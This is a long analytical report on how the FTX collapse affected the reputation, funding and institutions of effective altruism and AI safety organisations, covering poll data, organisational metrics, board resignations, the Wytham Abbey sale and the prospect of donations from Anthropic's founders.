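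The movement later began to grow again. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports growth of 20–25% in 2025 at each level of engagement with its programmes, after moderate declines in the previous two years. This growth is evidence that newcomers were willing to join, but it doesn't show that the people who lost trust in 2022 had regained it.

### How many Americans had heard of effective altruism?

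Asking people directly whether they have heard of effective altruism overstates how many have, because the words are familiar and many people say yes out of politeness or by mistake. In one set of surveys, 8% of Americans said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented.

Rethink's researchers therefore asked people who claimed to know the term to explain it in their own words. An answer met the looser standard if it hinted at some of the movement's core ideas. To meet the stricter one, it had to refer to those ideas unmistakably or mention a person or scandal linked to the movement. The researchers excluded definitions copied from the internet.

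Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a poll of 6,130 Americans in April 2022, which provides a baseline from before the collapse.

| Date | Claimed to have heard of it | Looser check | Strictest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | – | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

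The FTX collapse clearly did not make effective altruism widely known. The surveys cannot show whether awareness really fell, because the figures are too small and the checks changed too much from one survey to the next.

In 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism and that 81% of those approved of it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* rejects the first figure as "exceptionally unlikely to be true", since it is similar to the share of people who claim familiarity before anyone checks whether they know what the movement is. This also makes the approval figure less reliable, because if most of the people who said they were familiar with the movement had never heard of it, many of them approved only because its name sounds pleasant.

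### What the few who knew it thought

Most people who had actually heard of effective altruism liked it. But in *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 Americans, all nine people who mentioned FTX when explaining what effective altruism was viewed the movement negatively. They made up more than half of everyone who viewed it negatively.

Those nine had a large effect because only about 39 people passed the strict check. Of these, 51% were positive and 38% negative. Without the nine, roughly two-thirds would have been positive and a fifth negative. The check also gave FTX extra weight, since a person could pass it by knowing only about the movement's link to Bankman-Fried.

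The next wave of the same project reached about 5,600 people in early 2025. According to Rethink Priorities, 65–70% of those who knew of effective altruism felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. Those who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism about 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but FTX may not have caused it. People who have heard of FTX probably read more technology and finance news, where they may have seen other criticisms of the movement.

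Memories of the scandal were also fading. Between the two waves, the share of Americans who said they had heard of FTX fell from 19% to 16%, and the share for Bankman-Fried fell from about 22% to 20%. Most of these people had never heard of effective altruism, so they had no reason to think worse of it. In the second wave, 16 in every 100 Americans recognised FTX, and at least 14 of those 16 would not have known the movement even if everyone who passed the looser check also knew of FTX.

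The survey team also read a short description of the movement to people who had not heard of it, and 57% liked it, down from 64% the year before. The drop was largest among Republicans. FTX probably did not cause it, since these people did not know the movement and the description did not mention the scandal. The description did list AI as one of the movement's concerns, but nobody tested whether that affected the responses.

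### Students and the press

AI safety recruits many of its researchers from universities, so students matter more to the field than most of the public do. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink surveyed American students and found 233 who had encountered effective altruism. Only 13 of them, or 5.6%, brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. In May 2023, organisers of university groups rated their worry about how other students saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it.

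These results are reassuring, but the question in the student survey was the wrong one for measuring damage. A student who first heard of effective altruism from a friend in 2021 and came to dislike it because of FTX would have answered about the friend. One critic suggested asking people what concerns, if any, they had about the movement. The interviews also ended months before Bankman-Fried's trial put the story back in the news.

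Nobody seems to have published measurements of how press coverage of the movement changed after FTX, but Google search data offers a rough substitute. Worldwide searches for "effective altruism" spiked when FTX went bankrupt and were back to their earlier level by March 2023. Related searches, however, became more negative. Of the 19 most common, one was clearly negative in early 2022 and eight were in the summer of 2023, four of them about FTX.

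AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) still describes the movement as "badly damaged" by the collapse of FTX four years earlier. Readers who first learn about effective altruism from that story also learn about FTX.

### Does it matter what most people think?

In 2023 staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism found the polls somewhat reassuring. They reasoned that few people outside the movement had heard of it, so few could have turned against it, and that effective altruists who had lived through months of argument about FTX were likely to overestimate how much outsiders cared.

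This argument would be strong for a charity that raises money from the public. Oxfam lost thousands of regular givers because ordinary people had heard of it. An AI safety group in 2023 depended on a few large donors, some university departments, a pool of specialised recruits and the officials who decided whom to invite to meetings. Their opinion of the group could collapse without changing the results of a national poll. If 20,000 Americans mattered in this way, a random sample of 5,600 adults would be expected to include fewer than one of them.

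These people were also far more likely than the average American to know about the movement. *Pulse 2024* estimated from other work that awareness at elite American universities could be above 10%, at least five times the national figure. Nearly all donors to the field and reporters who cover AI would have heard of both effective altruism and FTX. In the 2025 survey, people who knew of both gave the movement its lowest ratings.

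One reader of the results asked why the team had not surveyed people in technology and policy instead. The team replied that it would gladly do so if someone paid for it. It also defended polling the general public because officials find it hard to act against public opinion and elites take some of their views from everyone else. That is a good reason to track public opinion over the long run, but it does not show that the movement was safe in 2023, when the public had almost no opinion of it.

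The evidence about officials and other influential people is mostly hearsay. Some members reported that FTX had unusually alarmed people working in policy. A community organiser wrote that friendly organisations had refused to be publicly linked with the movement because its name put off the people they needed to persuade, especially in the United States. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism guessed that members working in policy were overestimating how much anyone else cared. All of these people had an interest in the answer. A survey of a few hundred congressional aides, science journalists and foundation staff would have been better evidence than any of their impressions.

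None of these surveys measured trust in AI safety organisations such as the Alignment Research Center or the Center for AI Safety either. An aide who distrusted effective altruism may not have known that a research group was connected with it, or may have assumed a connection that did not exist.

### After the attacks of September 2026

Low public awareness protects a movement's reputation less when the government attacks it by name. In mid-September 2026, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and other officials joined in. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) raises the possibility that the attacks could give effective altruism its biggest platform yet. Many Americans may have first heard of the movement from these attacks.

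The attacks do not seem to have destroyed support for effective altruism among people who know of it. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, says that most people familiar with its tenets support it, citing an article in *The Economist* from 1 October. Singer helped to start the movement and was writing to defend it. Majorities of those who knew of effective altruism also liked it in 2024 and 2025, so we cannot tell from another majority whether the attacks changed anyone's mind. Pollsters would need to repeat the 2025 questions, with the same checks on who had really heard of the movement, and see whether people who have since heard of it are as favourable as the small group who already knew of it.

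## Which organisations lost standing, and which recovered?

Organisations that recruit people and raise money for effective altruism declined for about two years after FTX failed, but by 2025 most were growing again. AI safety groups that do technical work kept their access to governments and leading AI companies, even if they had taken FTX's money. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, but its troubles with the university went back to 2020.

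| Organisation | Link to FTX | What changed afterwards | Rival explanation | Position in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Part of Effective Ventures; Bankman-Fried had worked there and sat on its board | Fewer people used its programmes in 2023 and 2024 | 2022 was an unusually good year; other scandals followed in 2023 | Growing again, with 66 staff |
| 80,000 Hours | Bankman-Fried was an early donor and its model of earning to give | Demand for its advice seems to have held up | ChatGPT made more people want to work on AI | Has left Effective Ventures |
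| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Funded many of the same groups; Karnofsky had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried | Paused most new longtermist grants in late 2022 | Meta's shares had fallen | By far the largest AI safety funder |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million in grants | The FTX estate sought a subpoena; officials and executives kept working with it | Interest in its subject surged after ChatGPT | Still active in research and policy |
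| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.25 million grant, since returned | Its founder joined the US government in 2024 | His earlier research had made his name | Still does theoretical research |
| METR | Began as a team inside ARC | Became a separate organisation | AI companies needed outside testers | A leading evaluator of AI models |
| Lightcone | About $4 million in grants | Ran out of money, then faced a lawsuit | It lost a funder, whatever people thought of it | Runs LessWrong and Lighthaven |
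| Future of Humanity Institute | Shared people and donors with the movement | Closed in April 2024 | Oxford had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 | Closed |

### Subscribers, donors and pledges

The Centre for Effective Altruism's newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month from mid-2020 until FTX failed, then lost about 150 a month for most of the following year. From its launch in 2017 until December 2022, EA Funds, which pools donations to make grants, had more donors each month than in the same month a year earlier. Donor numbers usually rose by about a third between November and December, when many people do their giving for the year, but in 2022 they rose by only 6%.

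A change that abrupt, within weeks of the bankruptcy, was probably due to FTX. Other comparisons between 2022 and 2023 are harder to interpret, because 2022 was an exceptional year for the movement. MacAskill's book came out that August with a large publicity campaign. Monthly views of the movement's main web page had stayed between 10,000 and 20,000 for years, but reached about 50,000 in October. FTX also paid for some of the growth. In nine months, its Future Fund supplied roughly 15% of the $290 million in known movement-building grants made between 2012 and 2023.

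Giving What We Can signed up about 70% fewer people in 2023 than in 2022. Leaving out January, when the charity did not run its usual pledge drive, hardly changes the figure. Some of the fall would have happened even without the FTX fraud.

Donations through EA Funds were falling before FTX collapsed. In the first nine months of 2023, donors gave 23% less than in the same months of 2022 and 57% less than in the same months of 2021. This implies a drop of about 44% between 2021 and 2022, which the collapse cannot have caused because Bankman-Fried was still the movement's leading donor at the time. A few very large gifts can swing these totals.

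| Measure | Before the collapse | 2023 and 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | Gaining about 290 a month | Losing about 150 a month in 2023 | Nearly 64,000 in early 2026, after growth in 2025 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 is the baseline | About 70% fewer in 2023 | More than 1,000 in a year, up 24% |
| EA Forum users | Active users up 143% in the year to October 2022 | No change in the year to August 2023 | 11,419 people logged in during 2025, up 1% |
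| Attendance at EA Global in London | Lower in 2022 than in 2023 | About 1,500 in 2023 and 1,400 in 2024 | 1,596 in 2025 |
| EAGx regional conferences | 9 in 2022 | 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024 | 3,238 people in 2025, up 13% |

Several of the 2025 figures come from Li's *CEA is growing again* (2026), which shows that much of the Centre's return to growth came from new or expanded events. Attendance at online events more than doubled to 2,630, the same number that *Celebrating wins discussion thread* gives for a single online conference, EA Connect. The Centre also supported nine small local summits, up from three. On the EA Forum, where members had argued about FTX for months, the number of people who both read widely and posted fell slightly, from 1,809 in 2024 to 1,798 in 2025.

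Giving What We Can now has about 12,000 members, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). Attendees of CEA's 2025 conferences made 151 pledges to give away a tenth of their income. EA Funds has recovered unevenly. Its animal welfare fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the three years before, but CEA says the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety, is in "maintenance mode" until it has a full-time head.

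### Conferences and careers

The movement's conferences fared better after the collapse than its newsletter did. Attendance at the largest, EA Global in London, rose in the first year and dipped in 2024. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports that attendance then reached a record for the series.

The 2024 dip came when the Centre was trying to save money. *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* (2024) explains that the Centre cut its spending on the London venue and catering from $1.7 million to $800,000. Attendees at all its main conferences also paid a larger share of the cost. Some people the Centre wanted to attend did not apply because they feared they would get less out of a conference than their place cost the movement, so they apparently still cared how the movement spent its money.

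Attendance is also an imperfect measure of demand because the Centre selects who can come and venues have limited space. The number of applications would be a better measure, but the Centre has not published a series that covers the collapse. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in April 2023 that he had heard applications did not seem affected. In 2025, 2,943 different people attended EA Global conferences, 28% more than the year before, and the Centre says it did not lower its standards.

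Anthropic's leaders keep their distance from the movement, but the company's staff have kept attending its conferences. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 of them, including three recruiters, registered for one in San Francisco in February 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab together sent fewer than half as many people.

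Demand for career advice also seems to have held up. Todd said in the spring of 2023 that 80,000 Hours' figures looked unaffected, and numbers the charity released later that year showed no large effect from FTX either. The scandal may still have reduced demand, with the loss hidden by new interest in AI. Many people had just come to believe, because of ChatGPT, that AI would matter to their careers, and 80,000 Hours had been recommending work on AI risk for years.

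Hiring at the Centre for Effective Altruism provides better evidence of damage. The Centre had planned to build a communications team of seven but finished 2025 with three. It says perceived damage to the movement's reputation makes some candidates nervous. One applicant told a member of staff that she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put effective altruism on her CV. The Centre still grew from 42 core staff to 66 during the year, though 13 of its 38 new employees had transferred from other parts of Effective Ventures.

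The Centre gives other reasons for the shortfall, such as a small pool of suitable people and the demands of building a team from nothing. Communications staff also have to defend the movement's name in public, unlike researchers at AI safety groups. The Centre's difficulty is therefore weak evidence about recruitment at ARC or the Center for AI Safety, neither of which seems to have published application numbers from before and after the collapse.

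### Funding for AI safety

Published grants offer only a rough measure of how AI safety funding changed. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) added up the main funders' grants by cause and at first described a steady decline since 2022 and FTX. The author later added missing data and revised some of the conclusions. Grants for long-term risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, held steady between 2022 and 2024 in one version and fell by about 13% in the other. The figures for 2025 were too incomplete to use, because funders publish grants at different times of year.

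Even a 13% fall would have been small for a field that had just lost one of its two largest donors. The end of FTX's grants could explain the fall even if no remaining donor had lost trust in any organisation.

The field did not find another donor the size of Coefficient Giving to replace FTX. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* ranks Coefficient Giving as the biggest AI safety funder by far. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that 86% of that, or about $29 million, went to AI. The bulletin also lists Manifund, a platform for small grants, at about $6 million a year and the Long-Term Future Fund at about $3 million.

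Smaller projects depended most on this handful of funders. *barkbellowroar's quick takes* noted that the Atlas Fellowship, which FTX had also funded, later announced that it was shutting down. Lightcone barely survived. It would have had the same gap in its budget if Bankman-Fried had lost his fortune honestly, but the FTX estate would have had no reason to sue without the fraud.

### Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

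Academic work on existential risk arguably began at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005. Many of effective altruism's ideas about the long-run future came from its staff. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a single page with a four-paragraph statement replaced the institute's website on 16 April 2024.

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, the department it belonged to. It said the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. Anders Sandberg, one of its senior researchers, called this "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in the institute's final report, as quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* (2024). Bostrom also complained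 of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*.

Oxford gave no reason for closing the Future of Humanity Institute. In a statement printed in Daily Nous's *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the university called the closure a difficult decision, thanked the researchers and said that others at Oxford would probably continue to work in the field.

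Neither side mentioned FTX, and the institute's hiring freeze began more than two years before FTX failed, so the collapse cannot have caused it. The freeze alone might have been enough to close the institute. Academic researchers often work on fixed-term contracts, so a group that cannot hire or raise money shrinks each time a contract ends.

The reasons for the decision of late 2023 are less clear. By then FTX had failed and Bostrom had apologised for his racist email. Either could have made the faculty less willing to rescue the institute, but nobody has produced evidence that they did. Some of the institute's own people thought the institute had contributed to the breakdown. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down* (2024) includes a passage that compares the institute to a fish that had grown too big for its hole in the reef, and adds that a growing organisation also has to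 adjust its relations with its neighbours.

80,000 Hours had removed a line about its affiliation with the institute from its website by 21 February 2023, six weeks after Bostrom's apology. The same edit removed the names of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can and another Oxford institute, so 80,000 Hours may have been tidying the page rather than reacting to the apology.

### Did officials and AI companies keep their distance?

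If the FTX collapse had made AI safety groups too disreputable to work with, governments and AI companies should have avoided them in 2023 and 2024. Civil servants had reason to be careful, because they may have to defend a bad appointment to ministers and reporters.

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, less than seven months after FTX went bankrupt. The statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories may not have known about the center's FTX grants, since the FTX estate did not seek to subpoena the center until October.

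Events after the subpoena request are therefore more informative. In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, with the center's lobbying arm as one of its official sponsors. He could easily have found another sponsor if he had thought the center's name would hurt the bill.

The British government was also willing to work with former grantees. In September 2023 its Frontier AI Taskforce announced partnerships with the Center for AI Safety and with ARC's evaluation team, which soon became METR. It also put Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, on its advisory board. The taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute that November. Jade Leung, who had helped start the Centre for the Governance of AI inside the Future of Humanity Institute, became the new institute's chief technology officer.

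In March 2024, when Christiano was expected to join the new US AI Safety Institute, press reports said that staff at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, were threatening to resign. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The government still appointed him head of AI safety the following month.

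The reported objection was to Christiano's ideas and associations, not to FTX or ARC's grant. FTX may still have contributed, since many people had first heard of effective altruism through it. But OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman only four months earlier, and many commentators had blamed effective altruism for that too, so a scientist who wanted to keep the movement out of a government laboratory in 2024 had reasons other than FTX.

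METR's relations with AI companies also survived. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described tests that ARC had run to see whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI had probably arranged the tests before FTX failed, but it could have left ARC's name out of the report. METR still tests new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic's revised safety policy recommended that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and Transformer named METR as one of the obvious candidates.

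Few organisations could do METR's work, which probably protected its reputation. An AI company that wanted an outside opinion on whether its model was dangerous had only a handful of testers to choose from, and could judge METR by its results. Similarly, Oscar winners suffered less from working with blacklisted colleagues in the 1950s. For the same reason, METR's success is weak evidence about groups that are easier to replace, such as a small policy group hoping for a first meeting with a congressional aide. If an aide quietly declined such a meeting because of FTX, there would probably be no record of it.

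### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, so they have promised about 1.35 billion.

Nobody knows what those shares will be worth when the founders give them away. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the pledges came to about $38 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts them at $112 billion at the offer price, or roughly $83 a share. World Journal's figure of about $150 billion seems to be based on the higher price the shares reached once trading began. The shares had fallen below the offer price by the following Tuesday, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom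 för välgörenhet*, so charities had gained and lost about $40 billion on paper in less than a week.

The Financial Times, as reported by Dagens PS, counted more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who had signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. The Wall Street Journal's count, as summarised by Madata.gr (2026), was at least 50 people, including investors. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the signatories are only around 1% of the workforce, though several are among its richest members. The company matches employees' gifts with its own shares and plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund.

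How much of this will go to AI safety is unknown. Charities and journalists also discuss other recipients, including groups working on extreme poverty and animal welfare. But even a small share would greatly increase the AI safety field's funding. If the founders gave 1% of $112 billion to AI safety in one year, that would be nearly 40 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI work in 2025.

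Some donors are already planning around the expected money. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, argued in December 2025 that if a flood of donations was coming, a dollar would do more good if given before it arrived than after. That reasoning makes sense for a donor deciding when to give, but it would be dangerous for a charity to hire based on the same forecast.

### Is this FTX again?

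The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one important way. FTX's grants came from companies that owed the money to their customers, so the estate could demand it back. When an Anthropic employee sells shares on the stock market, the money comes from a buyer who has accepted the risk of loss. If Anthropic later failed, its creditors would ordinarily have no claim on what the employee gave to charity. Kaufman made the same point to Transformer, which also notes that Anthropic sells a real product for real revenue.

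A charity can also check more of what it is told. Anthropic has to publish audited accounts, and anyone can look up its share price. Nobody outside FTX could check Bankman-Fried's fortune this way.

Donations from legitimate sources can also fail to arrive. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, a charity that expects a donation is in much the same position as a Future Fund grantee waiting for an instalment. Those grantees lost money because of a fraud, but a fall in the share price or a donor's change of mind would cause the same budget shortfall.

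Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told AP that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. AI safety groups will find that lesson hard to follow, because their main funders all invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, were early investors and moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round. A crash in AI shares could therefore shrink the field's two main existing sources of money while wiping out much of the new one. Something similar happened in 2022, when Meta's shares fell and FTX collapsed within months of each other.

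Coefficient Giving has tried to widen its donor base and has raised more than $300 million from other donors in the past few years, but that money is for global health and wellbeing, so it does not help AI safety groups. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organisation might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". Other advisers to rich donors, such as Longview Philanthropy, also hope to direct some of the Anthropic money. Applicants could then approach more advisers, but the grants would still come from the same fortune.

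Anthropic's money also creates a conflict of interest that was much smaller with FTX. Bankman-Fried's companies owned part of an AI developer, but the groups he funded did not assess crypto exchanges, whereas AI safety groups do assess Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. Although those donations would not come from Anthropic itself, a reviewer that depended on them would have a reason to stay on good terms with its employees.

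Groups that want to stop or slow AI development will probably feel the effect first. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. She is a disappointed applicant, and a funder can have other reasons to reject a protest group. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, still thought it reasonable to suspect that organisations like hers would receive little of the Anthropic money.

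## How did organisations distance themselves?

Condemning Bankman-Fried was easy, and many groups linked to him did so within days, but weakening those links took years. Trustees left their boards, and Effective Ventures sold a manor house and broke itself up. The effective altruism movement's largest funder changed its name in 2025 but did not cite FTX as a reason.

### The first statements

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 in a letter signed by five people, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill. They wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They condemned deception by FTX's leaders in the strongest terms, but only "to the extent that" it had happened. MacAskill posted his own thread on Twitter the following night.

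The next day, the Centre for Effective Altruism published its three-paragraph *Statement on recent events* (2022). The Centre wrote that if Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers, he had not followed the movement's principles, and that "Effective altruism is not about a single individual."

All three statements were conditional, which was reasonable when nobody had been charged. MacAskill thought it more likely than not that FTX had misused deposits and promised to apologise if he was wrong. The statements' omissions were a bigger weakness. The Centre did not mention that Bankman-Fried had worked for it and sat on its board. MacAskill wrote of his "self-hatred" at having been deceived but did not mention the complaints he had heard about Alameda.

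The first reply under *A personal statement on FTX* asked MacAskill what checks he had made before advising the Future Fund, and whether he had known of the 2018 dispute. Forum users rated that reply almost as highly as the statement. Another reader quoted a profile's account of MacAskill offering Bankman-Fried his job at the Centre.

In the comments under the resignation letter, former Alameda employees began to describe the 2018 split publicly. One remembered telling at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, and assumed they had taken it as hyperbole. Another disputed parts of the story and said there was "no elaborate conspiracy". Four months before TIME published its report, readers of these comments could already learn that there had been warnings.

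80,000 Hours was more candid about its own part. In *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), it admitted that it had celebrated Bankman-Fried's apparent success and presented him as a good example. It took down the passages that praised him and later its links to the Future Fund, which it had recommended as an employer and a source of grants. It told readers what it was removing and left up some discussions of him for transparency. An admission like this is more believable than a condemnation because critics can quote it.

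Not everyone in the movement liked the condemnations. Rethink Priorities (2022) condemned "any potential fraud" at FTX "unequivocally and in the strongest possible terms". Oliver Habryka replied that he was hesitant about such sentences, because being a good person is "hard and messy" and working out which moral principles to follow takes a lot of thought. He had a point about the wording, since nobody defends fraud and readers learn very little when a group says it opposes fraud.

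### Leaving the boards

Beckstead and MacAskill remained trustees of Effective Ventures for most of the following year.

| Date | Trustee | Board | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rebecca Kagan | US | Disagreed with the boards' strategy and approach |
| 23 August 2023 | Nick Beckstead | UK and US | Recusal left him unable to contribute enough |
| 21 September 2023 | William MacAskill | UK | Recusal from much of the board's business |
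| Announced February 2024 | Tasha McCauley, Claire Zabel | UK | Had wanted to leave about a year earlier |
| Announced February 2024 | Nicole Ross | US | Had wanted to leave earlier |

Beckstead had recused himself since November 2022 from decisions in which he had a conflict of interest. Rose and lincolnq (2023) wrote in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* that this kept him out of the talks with the FTX estate and many of the charities' other decisions, because the collapse was important background to them. In *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*, lincolnq (2023) gave the same explanation for MacAskill.

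One forum member could not understand why the departures had taken so long. The member argued that if recusal had made Beckstead ineffective, that had been true since the first month, and that finding replacements for conflicted trustees should have been among the first problems to solve. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, called both departures "a really good call". Another member agreed but thought they should have come sooner.

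The delay was partly defensible. MacAskill had meant to stay until the board found new trustees, and recruitment went slowly. A charity under a regulator's inquiry also cannot safely lose half its board at once. When Effective Ventures' *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* announced the last three departures, a reader commented that the job looked "stressful and thankless" from outside and that a shortage of suitable candidates was unsurprising. But if the two men had left in November 2022, many people would have taken it as an acceptance of responsibility, whereas by September 2023 it looked like routine turnover.

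Kagan's resignation was distancing of another kind, since she was separating herself from the way the boards had handled the crisis.

The new trustees had fewer ties to Bankman-Fried, but some were still closely tied to the movement. Anna Weldon, who joined the American board in February 2024, was director of internal operations at Open Philanthropy, the charities' main funder.

### New rules about donors

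By the end of 2023 Effective Ventures had changed how its British and American charities worked together, rewritten its main policies and hired more in-house legal staff, according to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. It also tightened its checks on donors.

In the comments on the resignation letter, Habryka defended a less demanding form of distance, which was to disapprove of a donor but still take the money. He had said there that he considered Bankman-Fried dishonest and had warned colleagues about him, so another member asked why Lightcone had accepted Bankman-Fried's money. Habryka answered that he would take money from people who seemed immoral to him, as long as they gave it openly and willingly. He had even preferred Bankman-Fried's money to Open Philanthropy's, partly because this left Open Philanthropy, which he considered the better funder, with more to spend elsewhere.

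The other member suggested that a grantee with such doubts should publish them the day it receives the grant. Nobody could then read the grant as an endorsement, and the grantee would not have to worry about losing the freedom to speak later. The donor would either stop paying or show that it tolerates criticism. He pointed out that MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, had often criticised Open Philanthropy in public and did not seem to have lost funding as a result.

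If Lightcone had done this in March 2022, the warnings about Bankman-Fried would have reached many more people. But the rule is hardest to follow for the organisations with the most to lose. A new group with only one donor is unlikely to call him a liar when it receives his money, and Habryka said that almost everyone who had warned him about Bankman-Fried was visibly afraid of retaliation. No organisation seems to have adopted the idea as formal policy.

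### The sale of Wytham Abbey

Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside Oxford, in April 2022 to host workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run it. None of that money came from FTX, but the purchase became widely known just after the collapse. People who thought the movement spent its money on itself often cited the abbey as an example.

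In the spring of 2024, Effective Ventures announced that the venue would close. Bloomberg (2024) reported the listing together with the FTX settlement and gave the asking price as £15 million for 27 bedrooms, 18 bathrooms and 23 acres. The venue sold for £5.95 million on 11 November 2025.

The main reason for selling the abbey seems to have been the loss of FTX's money, with reputation second. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in a passage quoted under the Effective Ventures announcement that his organisation had agreed to the purchase when FTX was promising huge sums to the same causes. Because money looked plentiful, Open Philanthropy had lowered its standard for what was worth funding. After the collapse, there were more good uses for each remaining dollar, so Open Philanthropy raised its standard again, and the abbey no longer met it.

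The Open Philanthropy employee who reviewed the project gave a similar account in the same discussion, saying that the abbey would have easily met the standard in force before November 2022. He ranked public relations among his ten most important considerations but not the top three, below practical problems such as the number of bathrooms.

He also mentioned that some organisations might avoid holding events at the abbey for fear of being associated with it. Some of them cared more about avoiding effective altruism in general than about the bad press over the building. This evidence is second-hand, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it concerns decisions by particular organisations rather than answers to a poll.

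Berger regretted the damage to the movement's name. He wrote that he should have objected in 2022 to something people could parody as an "effective altruist castle", because it hurt many organisations that had nothing to do with it.

Some members thought the sale was a mistake for the same reason. A critic in the discussion of *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* did not believe the sale was based on a cost-effectiveness analysis, and argued that effective altruism was meant to replace charities that protect their own image instead of helping people. A researcher who had run events at the abbey said that nobody complains when the movement rents venues, even if they cost more per person per day.

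Selling the abbey also did little to repair the harm. One commenter reasoned that most of the damage to reputation had happened in the first year, so a sale would reverse little of it. Later coverage supports his view. The headline of Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) links the abbey to cryptocurrency, although the money for the house was "non-crypto", according to the article.

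### Why Effective Ventures broke itself up

The umbrella charity Effective Ventures was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism, the same name as its best-known project. Effective Ventures' *CEA Ops is now EV Ops* explains that the board changed the charity's name to end the confusion between the two. The change came before FTX failed, so it was not an attempt to hide from the scandal.

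The arrangement was a form of fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity lends its legal status to projects that have none of their own. The charity holds the bank accounts, signs the contracts and employs the staff. A new project can start in weeks without finding trustees or registering, and it shares lawyers and accountants with the charity's other projects.

In a crisis, projects housed in the same charity also share its legal problems. The Centre for Effective Altruism's FTX grant had legally gone to the charity that housed it, so any claim by the FTX estate was against that charity, which also held other projects' money. Donors could earmark gifts for one project, but few would have been confident about how well this protected the money from creditors. The Charity Commission likewise investigated the whole British charity. Even a project that had received no money from FTX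 therefore had recused trustees, lawyers who advised silence and a parent charity under inquiry.

When Effective Ventures announced its break-up in December 2023, Robinson wrote that the events of the previous year had made "the costs of centralization" much more apparent. This is the clearest case of an organisation itself giving FTX as a reason for restructuring. Robinson also thought that well-established projects would do better with structures designed for their own needs, and he expected the break-up to take one to two years.

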